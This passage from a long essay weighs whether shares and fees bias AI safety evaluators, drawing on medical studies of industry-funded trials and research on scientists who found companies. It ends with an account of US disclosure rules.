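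Critics are right that a ban on shares would leave other conflicts of interest in place. Every evaluator that studies unreleased models needs a developer's cooperation, and any skilled tester might hope for a job at one. But critics who conclude that shares are a minor issue overstate their case, because a founder can have more money at risk than an employee would gain from several years at a developer, and she usually has more say over what the evaluator publishes.

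A company's shareholders face these other pressures as well as the pressure from their shares. Goodfire needs access to OpenAI's models just as METR does, and its researchers could also take jobs at OpenAI. Staff at a nonprofit can't hope to profit from a takeover, but the nonprofit still needs access.

Removing one dependence can also strengthen another. If an evaluator gives up fees, it needs more money from donors, and if it then refuses donations from developers' employees, it has fewer donors to choose from. A large fund supported by many donors could ease this problem, but it wouldn't give the evaluator access to a developer's models.

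Anthropic's criteria for evaluators show how hard it is to remove every dependence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, as an organisation, appears to hold no equity in the companies it evaluates. Operational independence is much harder to achieve for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, uses Anthropic's equipment and can stay only as long as Anthropic allows.

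## Evidence from medicine on whether financial stakes change findings

Drug trials are well suited to studying whether money affects findings because they usually name their funder, test a main question set in advance and list the authors' financial interests. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence, comparing many thousands of trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Most of these studies examine who paid for a trial. Far fewer examine what the trial's authors stood to gain, and fewer still separate shares from fees.

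In nearly all of this research, the money comes from the company that makes the product being tested, so the findings apply most directly to a stake in the developer, such as a tester's shares in the company whose model she is testing. The closest medical parallel to a stake in an evaluator is a doctor who earns money from diagnostic tests and also advises on who should have them.

### Authors' ties and their conclusions

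In the mid-1990s, doctors were arguing in medical journals about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) classified articles from a 19-month period of the dispute as supportive, neutral or critical of the drugs, and asked their authors about financial relationships with drug companies. Among supportive authors, 96% had a relationship with a company that made the drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones.

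These authors all argued about the same drugs at the same time, so differences between products can't explain the gap. But the survey could not show whether the opinion or the money came first, since a company looking for a speaker would naturally invite a doctor who already liked its drug. More than a third of the critics also had ties to the manufacturers, so a tie didn't determine an author's view.

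Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, looked at trial results instead of opinions. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and checked whether each trial's first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions, had financial ties to the drug's manufacturer. They counted advisory and speaking fees, travel, jobs, shares and patents, but left out research grants because these go to institutions. They also searched the researchers' other papers, Google, a database of payments to US doctors and patent records, and found 34 researchers with ties they had not disclosed in the trial's publication. Of the 397 lead researchers, 58% had such a tie to the manufacturer, disclosed or not.

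Trials with such a tie had positive results more often:

| | Positive trials | Negative trials | Share positive | Odds of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one lead researcher had a tie | 103 | 29 | 78% | 103 ÷ 29 = 3.55 |
| No lead researcher had a tie | 33 | 30 | 52% | 33 ÷ 30 = 1.10 |

Medical papers compare such groups using either a risk ratio or an odds ratio. The risk ratio divides one share by the other, here 78% ÷ 52%, or 1.5. The odds ratio divides one set of odds by the other, here 3.55 ÷ 1.10, or 3.23. For either ratio, a value of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio is larger here because positive results were common in both groups. A positive result was only one and a half times as likely in one group as in the other, although readers often take an odds ratio of 3 to mean "three times as likely".

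Researchers with ties often work on trials that the manufacturer also pays for, so the funding might explain the difference. Ahn and colleagues adjusted for funding and got an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 1.7 to 7.7. Adjusting for the trial's size, phase, medical specialty and several other features changed the estimate only slightly, to 3.37. The study had too few trials without industry funding to tell whether personal ties also mattered in those trials.

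In their editorial *The ties that bind*, Andreas Lundh and Lisa Bero noted that earlier studies of trial authors' financial ties had conflicting results, partly because they did not separate those ties from the trials' funding. Jacintha Sivarajah of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry was less convinced by the finding of Ahn and colleagues. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Financial ties between researchers and the pharmaceutical industry*, she pointed out that 43% of the lead researchers were based in the United States, and said that in Britain, money for trials goes to organisations, not individuals. It's fair to ask whether the finding applies in Britain, but money paid to organisations can't explain it, because Ahn and colleagues did not count that money as a personal tie.

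### Shares separated from fees

Only 41 of Ahn's 397 lead researchers owned shares, too few to show much about shares in particular. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) separated shares from other financial interests in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, which covered 509 trials published in three leading medical journals between January 2013 and September 2015. They judged whether each trial had favoured the new treatment before looking at who had funded it, then recorded whether any of its authors had declared grants, fees, patents, a job at the company or shares in it.

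In 81 trials, at least one author owned shares in the company that funded the work. Of these trials, 75% favoured the treatment, compared with 40% of the others (a risk ratio of about 1.9). After adjustment for funding and the other interests, the odds ratio was 3.53 (confidence interval 1.59 to 7.86). None of the other interests had a clear association with the result after adjustment. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggested that shares are a special case because a good result can directly raise their price, whereas a fee for running a study need not depend on the result.

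Since industry-funded trials succeed more often and most shareholders worked on such trials, shares might simply be a sign of industry funding. The paper's counts suggest otherwise. Companies paid the whole cost of 148 trials, and exactly half of these had an author with shares. Between 73% and 82% of the trials with shareholders had favourable results, compared with between 43% and 53% of those without. (The counts give only a range because the 81 trials include seven that companies funded only in part.)

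The effect of owning shares is harder to separate from the effect of employment. Three-quarters of the fully industry-funded trials had an author who worked for the company, and companies often give employees shares. A shareholder among the authors may therefore be a sign that the company closely controlled the trial, which could affect the result even if nobody owned shares. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado warned that the interests overlap and that readers should interpret the adjusted figures cautiously.

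The paper also mistakenly reports that partly industry-funded trials had 2.5 times the odds of success of nonprofit ones. By its own counts, the two groups succeeded about equally often, at 40% and 38%. The unadjusted figures for shares do match the counts. Still, this is one study of three journals, and it recorded only whether authors declared shares, not how many they owned, so it can't show whether a founder's 10% stake has more influence than an employee's few hundred shares.

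### Guidelines, votes and opinion pieces

AI safety researchers who speak in public or advise governments often interpret evidence that somebody else produced. Doctors do the same when they write treatment guidelines and editorials or vote on whether a regulator should approve a drug. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) combined the available studies of such work in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. In their results, a ratio above 1 means that people with financial conflicts of interest favoured the drug or device more often than people without them.

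| What the studies compared | Number | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews, whose authors choose which studies to discuss | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types of document together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
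| Individual committee members' votes | 17,816 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |

For each type of document on its own, the interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* makes this point about guidelines and calls the true extent of the influence uncertain. The combined estimate is more precise, but Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. They also warned that 15 of their 21 studies compared documents that differed in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered.

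The votes give the most precise estimate, and the effect is small. If half the members without a conflict of interest voted for approval, a ratio of 1.14 would mean that 57% of members with a conflict did. A difference of that size could change a close vote but would rarely matter when the evidence was clear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its rules on committee members' interests in 2008, and the one study that covered only later meetings found a weaker association than the others. The stricter rules may have removed the members with the most troubling interests, but the later committees also considered different drugs, which could explain the weaker association.

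Opinion pieces have the highest estimate, and Nejstgaard and colleagues suggested that this is because opinion writers have more room for interpretation. If that is the reason, public warnings about AI could be more open to bias than measurements of how often an attack works. But the true ratio for opinion pieces could be anywhere from slightly below 1 to more than 7. Unlike Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between shares and other financial interests, though they had little data on this point.

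One study in the review examined a financial interest closer to that of someone who owns part of an evaluator. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist (a doctor who reads the scans) among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening. Radiologists often earn part of their living from screening, much as the founder of a red-teaming company earns money when developers order more tests. But they also know a great deal about screening and may recommend it because they have seen it work. With only 12 guidelines, the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so even the association is uncertain.

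### Company-funded research

Much more evidence concerns manufacturer-funded trials, whether or not the researchers gained personally. Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003), in *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, reviewed research published between 1980 and 2002. They combined eight articles covering 1,140 studies and found that industry-funded studies were more likely to reach conclusions that favoured industry (odds ratio 3.6).

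Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a larger review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). It drew on 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

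The earlier estimate, 3.6, is an odds ratio and the later one, 1.34, is a risk ratio, so they can't be compared directly. If half of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, an odds ratio of 3.6 would put the share for industry-funded studies at 78%, and a risk ratio of 1.34 would put it at 67%. The later estimate is therefore lower, but by much less than a direct comparison of the two ratios would suggest.

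More recent trials follow the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. Favourable results were common in both groups, perhaps partly because journal editors and readers pay more attention to treatments that work.

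Cochrane's reviewers also found that industry-funded trials were generally not badly run. They were about as good as other trials at assigning patients to treatments fairly and following them up, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the kinds of bias usually checked for could not explain why these trials favoured their sponsors.

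### How results can mislead without false data

Drug companies have a strong motive to seek favourable results. Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, pointed out that an unfavourable trial can be a serious financial risk for its sponsor, and that this risk may bias how the research is designed and reported. The methods of biasing results described below do not require inventing patients or changing measurements.

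A sponsor can choose a weak comparison. A new painkiller will look better against a placebo, or against too low a dose of a rival, than against the best existing treatment at its proper dose. Bekelman said in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that companies tend to fund designs that favour their products. The patients may be real and the arithmetic correct, but the trial doesn't show whether the new drug is better than the best existing treatment, which is what most doctors want to know.

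The choice of outcome can also affect what a trial finds. A drug may improve a blood test without helping patients live longer, and trials that measure only the blood test are quicker and more likely to succeed. Measuring many outcomes also creates more chances for a drug to appear to work by luck. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. With five unrelated measures, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A paper that stresses the successful measure and barely mentions the other four would mislead its readers even if all its numbers were correct.

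Researchers make further choices when they analyse the data, such as which patients to exclude or where to draw the line between improvement and failure. Companies are often involved at this stage. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Only one had its data entered by academic authors without the sponsor or a contractor taking part. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 US government-funded scientists, in which 15.5% said they had changed a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source.

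Authors can also describe disappointing results in hopeful language. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined 31 reviews of research on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, and assessed each review's results separately from its conclusions. In 22 of the reviews, at least one author had a financial conflict of interest with the food industry. Only 4 of these had results that favoured the drinks, but 18 had favourable conclusions, so at least 14 had a more favourable conclusion than their results supported. Only one of the nine reviews without such a conflict had a favourable conclusion.

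Finally, a sponsor may not publish a disappointing trial at all. Suppose companies and universities each run 100 equally good trials, and half of each group succeed. Universities publish everything, while companies publish all 50 successes but only 30 of the 50 failures. The published success rate would be 50% for universities and 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, for companies. The risk ratio would be 1.25, almost exactly what Cochrane found, even though every published paper was accurate.

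Nobody knows how much of the real difference comes from unpublished trials. Ahn and colleagues noted that many results remain unpublished even for trials listed in a public registry. But universities have unpublished failures too, because journal editors may have little interest in a small trial that found no effect. If universities leave failures unpublished as often as companies do, non-publication would make both look more successful without creating a gap between them.

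### Other explanations for the association

Manufacturers choose which drugs to test and usually pay for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, so their trials should succeed more often than average even if everyone involved is scrupulous. Adjusting for a trial's phase and size only partly corrects for this, because it can't fully account for how promising the drug already looked. People inside the company may know that better than anyone else, and they may also be the most likely to own its shares.

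Companies also choose researchers, and they have good reason to choose experts who already believe in the product. In that case, the belief leads to the money instead of the other way round. The same could easily happen in AI. A researcher who is convinced that hidden instructions on web pages will cripple AI agents is more likely than a sceptic to found a company that blocks those instructions. If she sold her shares, she would probably keep giving the same warnings.

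Choosing promising drugs to test can explain why industry-funded trials get better results, but not why their authors draw more favorable conclusions from those results. Cochrane's reviewers found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). The choice of drugs also cannot explain the disagreement over calcium-channel drugs, because both sides were discussing the same products. Sincere belief could explain these findings, because people who believe in a drug may interpret ambiguous data favorably even when no money is involved.

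An experimenter could separate the effect of money from that of belief only by deciding at random who pays whom, and nobody does this with real drug trials. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman did assign roles at random in their experiments on auditing, so participants' earlier beliefs could not explain the difference between the groups. Participants were still biased towards the side they had been told to work for. Together with the medical studies, this makes it likely that financial ties cause some of the association and that selection accounts for the rest, though the share due to each is unknown.

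Even a well-established average can't show whether money influenced a particular researcher. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied conflicts of interest in science, said in the same article as Bekelman that the effect appears "on a population scale". If 78 out of 100 trials with financial ties succeed and 52 would have succeeded anyway, nobody can identify the 26 whose results money changed.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

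Studies of published results miss harm that can occur before there are results to publish. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which was testing whether a weakened cold virus could safely carry a working gene into the liver. The researchers did not expect the trial to cure him. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days after the injection.

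James Wilson directed the university institute behind the trial. He had founded Genovo, a biotechnology company that helped fund the institute and had rights to develop its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. According to the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*, a 1980 law had encouraged such ties by letting institutions patent discoveries from publicly funded research and license others to develop them. Bekelman and his colleagues found that about two-thirds of academic institutions held shares in start-ups that sponsored research there.

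FDA investigators found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the limit in the trial's rules. They also found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. In 2005 the university paid more than $500,000 to settle a civil case with the US Justice Department, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human subjects. Neither admitted wrongdoing, and Wilson denied that money had influenced him.

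Nobody has proved that the financial interests caused any of these failures. Researchers who were careless, or who hoped to be first with a working gene therapy, might have made the same decisions without owning shares. The case matters because a financial interest could influence such decisions without anyone noticing. These decisions included whether a volunteer was well enough to take part and whether a side effect was worth reporting at once. The university was in a poor position to supervise Wilson's conflict of interest because it owned shares in the same company.

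An AI evaluator makes similar decisions during its work, such as whether to stop a test that is behaving strangely or how quickly to tell a client about an accident. Studies that compare only published findings would miss bias in those decisions too.

### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

The medical evidence fits some AI situations much better than others.

| Situation in AI | Closest medical equivalent | What the medical studies found | How well it fits |
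|---|---|---|---|
| A tester owns shares in the developer whose model she tests | A trial author owns shares in the company funding the trial | Adjusted odds ratio of 3.53 (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado) | Well, since both gain from a favourable result |
| A founder publishes a test of her own company's monitoring tool | The same | The same | Well, since she sells the product under test |
| A developer pays an evaluator to test its model | A manufacturer pays for a trial of its drug | Risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results (Cochrane) | Fairly well for published tests, less well for private ones meant to find faults |
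| A founder warns about a danger that her company tests for | A radiologist helps write guidelines on screening | Risk ratio of 2.10, but the interval includes 1 (Nejstgaard and colleagues) | Well in kind, but the evidence covers only 12 guidelines |

A drug investigator with shares in the manufacturer nearly always gains from a favourable result. The owner of an evaluation company may gain from alarming the public but also from reassuring reports on clients, which makes the bias harder to measure. Suppose shareholders write 100 reports on risks that deserve a score of 5 out of 10. They give a score of 7 in 50 general warnings and a score of 3 in 50 reports on clients. The average is 5, the same as an unbiased author's, although every report is wrong by two points. A study modelled on the medical ones would find no bias unless it analysed the warnings and the client reports separately.

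Medical trials also leave less room for judgement than most AI evaluations. Researchers normally state a trial's main outcome in advance, and regulators may examine the data before approving a drug. AI auditing has no agreed standard, and evaluators often choose their own attacks, thresholds and wording. If bias grows with the room for interpretation, as Nejstgaard and colleagues suggested, it could be larger in AI evaluations than in drug trials.

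But outsiders can check some AI findings much more easily than drug trial results. A rival who doubts a published attack on a public chatbot can try it the same day, while repeating a large drug trial may take years and cost millions. This should discourage evaluators from exaggerating findings about public models if they publish their methods, but not findings about unreleased models or rare catastrophes.

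The size of the stakes differs too. A trial author may own a tiny part of a huge drug company, whereas the founder of an evaluation company may own a tenth of a small one and have most of her wealth in it. Her bias could therefore be stronger, even though one paper on AI risk affects her company's value less directly than a drug trial affects the drug manufacturer's. The medical studies compared people who owned shares with people who didn't, so they can't show whether the size of the stake or the directness of the effect matters more.

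## Whether founding a company changes what scientists study and publish

A researcher who publishes only accurate results can still change what the public learns by choosing different topics or withholding some results. Studies that judge drug trials one at a time would not detect this. Economists and sociologists have looked for these effects among university scientists who start companies, patent their discoveries or take jobs in industry, mostly in the life sciences. Like the founders of AI evaluation companies, the scientists who start companies own part of a business that sells their own expertise.

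### Founders differ from their colleagues from the start

Successful scientists are more likely to start companies. At Imperial College London, 6.9% of senior faculty founded one between 2001 and 2011, compared with 1.2% of junior researchers, according to Fini, Perkmann and Ross in *Attention to Exploration*. For academics who founded a company during that period, a year's papers together drew an average of 84 citations over the next three years, compared with 29 for other academics. The founders' average includes papers they wrote before they had a company, so founding one can't explain the whole gap.

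Simply comparing founders with other scientists can be misleading, because founders may publish more even if starting a company has no effect on output. At a hypothetical university, 100 star scientists each write six papers a year and 1,000 ordinary scientists each write two. If 20 scientists from each group start companies and nobody's output changes, the founders average 4 papers a year and everyone else averages 2.3, because half of the founders are stars.

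Matching deals with this problem by comparing each founder with a colleague who has a similar background. A fixed-effects analysis compares each scientist's work before and after she founds a company, which removes the influence of anything about her that stays the same, such as talent.

A third method keeps everyone in the comparison but gives some people more weight. In the invented university, a star has a 20% chance of founding a company, so each star founder counts 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 times. An ordinary scientist has a 2% chance, so each ordinary founder counts 50 times. With these weights, the 40 founders represent 100 stars and 1,000 ordinary scientists, the same mix as the whole university. Weighting the non-founders similarly removes the false difference, and both groups average about 2.4 papers.

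Fixed-effects estimates can be wrong if scientists start companies at unusual moments in their careers. Someone who normally writes four papers a year might write six in a very good year, start a company because of that work, and then go back to four. Comparing later years with that good year would make it look as if starting the company had reduced the scientist's output by two papers a year.

In *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006) followed 3,862 academic life scientists between 1967 and 1999, 717 of whom held at least one patent. They found that scientists were more likely to apply for a first patent just after a year in which they had published a lot.

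Azoulay and colleagues' results depended heavily on the method they used. In a conventional comparison, scientists published 52% more papers a year once they had applied for a patent. Weighting reduced this to 29%, and fixed effects to 14%. The researchers suggested that the true figure might lie between 14% and 29%. None of these methods can correct for unrecorded differences, such as ambition.

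### How much founders publish

Lowe and Gonzalez-Brambila (2007) studied 150 professors of science and engineering who had started companies. They compared the founders with people from the same graduate schools and with co-authors at the same institution. The founders published more on average, and their output did not fall after they started their companies.

Toole and Czarnitzki explain in *Life Scientist Mobility from Academe to Industry* that how much founders published relative to their peers varied by field. Engineers who founded companies published more than both their graduate school peers and their co-authors. Founders in biomedicine published more than their graduate school peers but less than their co-authors, so whether they look unusually productive depends on the comparison group.

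Toole and Czarnitzki found that academic life scientists published significantly less after joining companies than before. They identified 89 who had held research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and later led projects at small companies under a government grant scheme. They compared them with 444 other NIH-funded scientists, chosen at random from the same broad areas of medicine. The 89 had published more than these peers while they were in academia.

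The scheme required project leaders to spend more than half their time at the company. That alone could explain the fall, since people with less time for research usually write fewer papers. The data did not show whether the scientists had founded the companies or owned shares in them.

Toole and Czarnitzki estimated the loss to universities at 26% fewer papers a year for each scientist who moved. This is what a university loses if the scientist leaves for good and an average NIH-funded colleague takes over the post, not the fall in the scientist's own output. The equivalent figure for patents is 206% fewer. Output can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that the scientists who left had been producing about three times as many patents as their peers. The version published in 2010, *Commercializing Science*, still concluded that the loss to academic research was more than trivial.

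In a follow-up, the same two researchers separated the scientists who left academia for good from those who left only partly or came back. According to a summary by ZEW, a German economic research institute, the part-timers and returners published as much as scientists who had never gone into business, while those who left permanently published less. Even the part-timers and returners did not return to their earlier high output. Working at a company may have reduced their output, or they may have joined after an unusually productive period that would have ended anyway.

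Most studies of scientists who found companies but stay at their universities find no harm to their research output. Science|Business' *Turning entrepreneurial doesn't stunt academic research output* describes an Italian study that compared 382 academics behind university spin-offs with similar academics who had no start-up. On average, starting a company did not seem to damage the founders' scientific performance. At Imperial, Fini and colleagues found a fall in output only among founders who left the university.

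One exception is Guido Buenstorf's 2009 study of senior scientists at Germany's Max Planck Society, which found that involvement in a company reduced research performance on some measures. When Fini and colleagues applied his method to senior faculty at Imperial, they found that founders' work had more impact. They suggested that the two groups were too different to compare directly. The Max Planck sample included 11 Nobel laureates, and its founders published almost nine papers a year, compared with six for senior faculty at Imperial. Scientists who are already that productive may lose more when a company distracts them from research.

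### What founders choose to study

Scientists' topics seem to change, though not by much. Azoulay and colleagues scored the "patentability" of each scientist's papers based on the words in their titles. A word scored highly if scientists with patents used it more than scientists without them. After a first patent application, a scientist's score rose by 5.3%. The share of papers written with someone from industry rose by 36%, which would take the average share from 7.5% to about 10%.

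These changes did not make the papers worse by the available measures, such as journal standing. The 2006 working paper found no effect on quality, and the version Azoulay and colleagues published in 2009 found a weak positive effect. A patent is a narrower financial interest than a founder's shares, because it covers a single invention, while shares gain value from anything that helps the company.

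Fini and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of ownership. They counted an academic as a founder only if she was a director when the company began and had significant control of it, for example by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes. Their analysis of topics covered 6,653 academics, including 143 founders. For each year, they checked whether an academic had published in a subject category new to her.

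After weighting and other adjustments, founders had 29% higher odds of publishing in a new category than non-founders. Non-founders did so in 21% of the years studied, and 29% higher odds would raise that to about 26%. Founding a company also led academics to publish more applied work.

In interviews, founders said that customers' problems had led them to new subjects. A professor of medicine knew nothing about vaccines until he developed a technique useful for making them. He based most of his later research on what he learned. An engineering professor designed a tool for the chemical and energy industries, but drug companies became interested in it, and their questions led him to research pharmaceuticals.

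A scientist can move into a new subject and follow the market at the same time. The vaccine researcher broadened his work by moving into a subject that was in demand. Other scientists had not necessarily neglected that subject, and Fini and colleagues did not test whether they had.

The researchers expected the move into new subjects to give founders' work more impact. Founders did get more citations, by one calculation 73 more for a year's papers, but the new subjects accounted for only about 5 of them. Founders also won more grants and industry contracts, but allowing for this did not remove the difference in citations. Unmeasured traits, such as a talent for promoting one's work, could still explain part of it.

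None of these studies shows what scientists stopped studying. Suppose a researcher writes ten papers a year, four on attacks that her company could defend against and six on other dangers. After founding the company, she writes 13, eight on attacks and five on other dangers. Her output has risen by 30%, which would appear as a gain in a study of productivity, but she publishes one paper fewer on the other dangers. If she still wrote six of those, the public would lose nothing from her extra work on attacks, even though the share of her papers that might help her company would have risen from 40% to 57%.

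A founder may also influence what other people study. Azoulay et al. thought the most important effects of patenting might be on a scientist's colleagues and students, whom they had not examined. A professor with industry contacts can help students find jobs in companies, and may give them projects related to her inventions. If so, a study that follows only her own papers would underestimate her influence on the field.

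### Delays and refusals to share

The link between business interests and secrecy is stronger. Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed 3,394 life scientists at the 50 US universities with the most NIH funding, and 2,167 replied. About 20% of respondents had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. About 9% had refused to share results with scientists at other universities.

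Compared with other scientists, those who were commercialising their research had 3.15 times the odds of having delayed publication and 2.45 times the odds of having refused to share. For example, if 15% of other scientists had delayed a paper, about 36% of the commercialisers would have. Having a research relationship with industry was much more weakly associated with delays, with an odds ratio of 1.34.

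Some scientists delayed publication until they had filed a patent, after which they could publish everything. Others wanted to protect their lead over rivals. But 28% of those who had delayed, about 115 people or one in 18 of those surveyed, said they had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results (Krimsky, 2018). These delays are the most worrying because they make the published evidence look better than it is, at least for a while. The published figures do not show how many of the 115 had a business interest in the result.

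Selection is a problem here too, because successful scientists receive more requests for data and so have more chances to refuse one. Someone who turns down one of 50 requests in three years counts as having refused. Blumenthal and colleagues adjusted for how much each scientist published, but this is only a rough guide to how many requests a scientist received. They also surveyed each scientist only once, so they couldn't tell whether people became more secretive after going into business.

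A later survey by Blumenthal's group found that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data, according to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*. Scientists who had withheld data were more likely to have industry ties beyond research funding. These rates are higher than in 1997 partly because the questions were broader. The survey also asked about keeping quiet in seminars and casual conversations, which scientists do for many reasons, according to Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed*.

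Academic ambition may cause more secrecy than money does. *Sharing in Science*, in American Scientist, describes a survey in which about 30% of geneticists had withheld unpublished results from other academics. Of these, 75% said a very important reason was to protect their students' ability to publish, 67% to protect their own, and 21% to honour agreements with industry sponsors.

Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory*, reached a similar conclusion from surveys of biologists, mathematicians and physicists. Secrecy had increased over 30 years, and by 1998 only 13% of experimental biologists felt safe discussing current work with everyone in their area. Secrecy was most closely related to fear that somebody else would publish first. Industry funding was associated with more secrecy, but collaboration with industry was associated with less. Patenting was associated with more secrecy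 in mathematics and physics but not in biology.

### Why the results are compatible

The studies seem to disagree about whether business is good or bad for science largely because they measure different things.

| Study | Whom it examined | Amount published | Topics | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and Gonzalez-Brambila | 150 professors who founded companies | No fall after founding | Not measured | Not measured |
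| Toole and Czarnitzki | 89 life scientists who went to work for companies | Fell after the move | Not measured | Not measured |
| Azoulay and colleagues | 717 life scientists with patents | 14% to 29% higher | Slightly more commercial | Not measured |
| Fini and colleagues | 143 founders with significant control of their companies | Fell only for founders who left the university | More applied, and more often new to the founder | Not measured |
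| Blumenthal and colleagues | 2,167 life scientists, some of them commercialising research | Not measured | Not measured | More delays and refusals among commercialisers |

The only direct conflict is over how much scientists publish, and the time they spend away from the university explains most of it. A scientist can also both publish more and withhold more. Someone who completes 12 projects and publishes 10 has a longer list of papers than a colleague who completes six and publishes them all, but she has also withheld two results, which a count of papers would not show.

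The evidence on topics is better than the evidence on sharing, because the researchers followed the same scientists for years and corrected for at least some differences between them. But the effects on topics are small, while the association between commercialisation and delay in sharing is large. It is reasonable to worry more about what founders withhold than about what they study, even though it is less certain that the business interest causes the withholding.

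### What similar effects would look like in AI safety

Nobody has published a comparable study of researchers who own shares in AI evaluation companies, so the claims below are predictions. They could easily be wrong, because life scientists work with patents and laboratory materials, while AI researchers mostly share papers, code and data.

Founders who stay at a university will probably publish about as many papers as before, with a modest shift towards subjects their companies can sell, such as attacks on models and tools for monitoring agents. They may also learn from customers about failures that academics had not noticed, as the founders at Imperial did. The shift will be hard to measure because these researchers were already interested in such subjects. Zico Kolter's team, for example, was publishing attacks on models before Gray Swan launched, so founding the company can't explain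 all of his work on attacks. This prediction would be wrong if founders left product research to their companies' staff and used their university time for something else.

Another prediction is that evaluators with shareholders will keep more of their test questions and attack records private. A company that has spent a million dollars on a set of tests won't want a rival to copy it. But evaluators, including nonprofits, also have a good scientific reason to keep tests private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has seen the answers.

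An evaluator can protect its tests and still publish sample questions, release old questions once it has replaced them, or let outside researchers inspect the tests under a confidentiality agreement. If a company refuses to do any of these things, the need to protect its tests becomes a less convincing explanation for its secrecy, though it may have promised a client confidentiality.

The third prediction is that founders will wait longer to publish new attack methods. A delay is often right, because a working attack on a popular model could help criminals, and developers need time to fix the weakness. But a company that sells defences could also use the delay to build a filter before its competitors know what to block.

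Suppose an evaluator finds an attack in March, the affected developers fix it by June, and the evaluator publishes the method in December, when its own filter goes on sale. Withholding the method until June has a clear safety reason. Withholding it for another six months needs a different reason, such as evidence that other models are still vulnerable. Some attacks have no complete fix, and in those cases even a researcher with no shares might choose to withhold the details for years.

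Safety is a much weaker reason for holding back reassuring results than for holding back attacks. If a founder's team finds that an attack rarely works outside the laboratory, or that a free defence stops it as well as the company's own product does, publishing the result would give criminals little help but could reduce the company's sales. A long delay in publishing such a result would be more suspicious than a similar delay for an attack. It would also be harder to detect, since outsiders seldom know that an unpublished result exists.

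## Whether disclosure corrects the bias

Disclosure is the most common response to a conflict of interest, partly because a researcher who tells readers or her employer about her shares can keep the shares and continue her work. Whether disclosure protects anyone depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. Medicine has three large disclosure systems, one each for researchers' employers, journal readers and the public.

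### How medicine collects disclosures

The US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, sets conflict-of-interest rules for the institutions it funds. Under the version in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *Policies of General Applicability*), everyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of a funded study must tell an official at their institution about any significant financial interest related to their work there. They must include the interests of a spouse and dependent children. They must disclose these interests by the time the institution applies for the grant, update the disclosure every year, and report new interests within 30 days.

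Under the US Public Health Service's 2011 rules, scientists must declare shares in a listed company if their value plus any payments from the company over the past year exceeds $5,000. They must declare any equity in a private company, including options that are worth nothing yet. The previous rules exempted a stake worth up to $10,000 if it was no more than 5% of the company, so they would have missed many early stakes in start-ups.

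The official then decides whether the research could affect the interest or the company behind it, and whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If both are true, the institution must adopt a management plan before it spends any of the grant. Under the plan, the institution may require the scientist to disclose the interest in publications or sell the shares, give an independent monitor power to protect the study, or assign part of the work to someone else.

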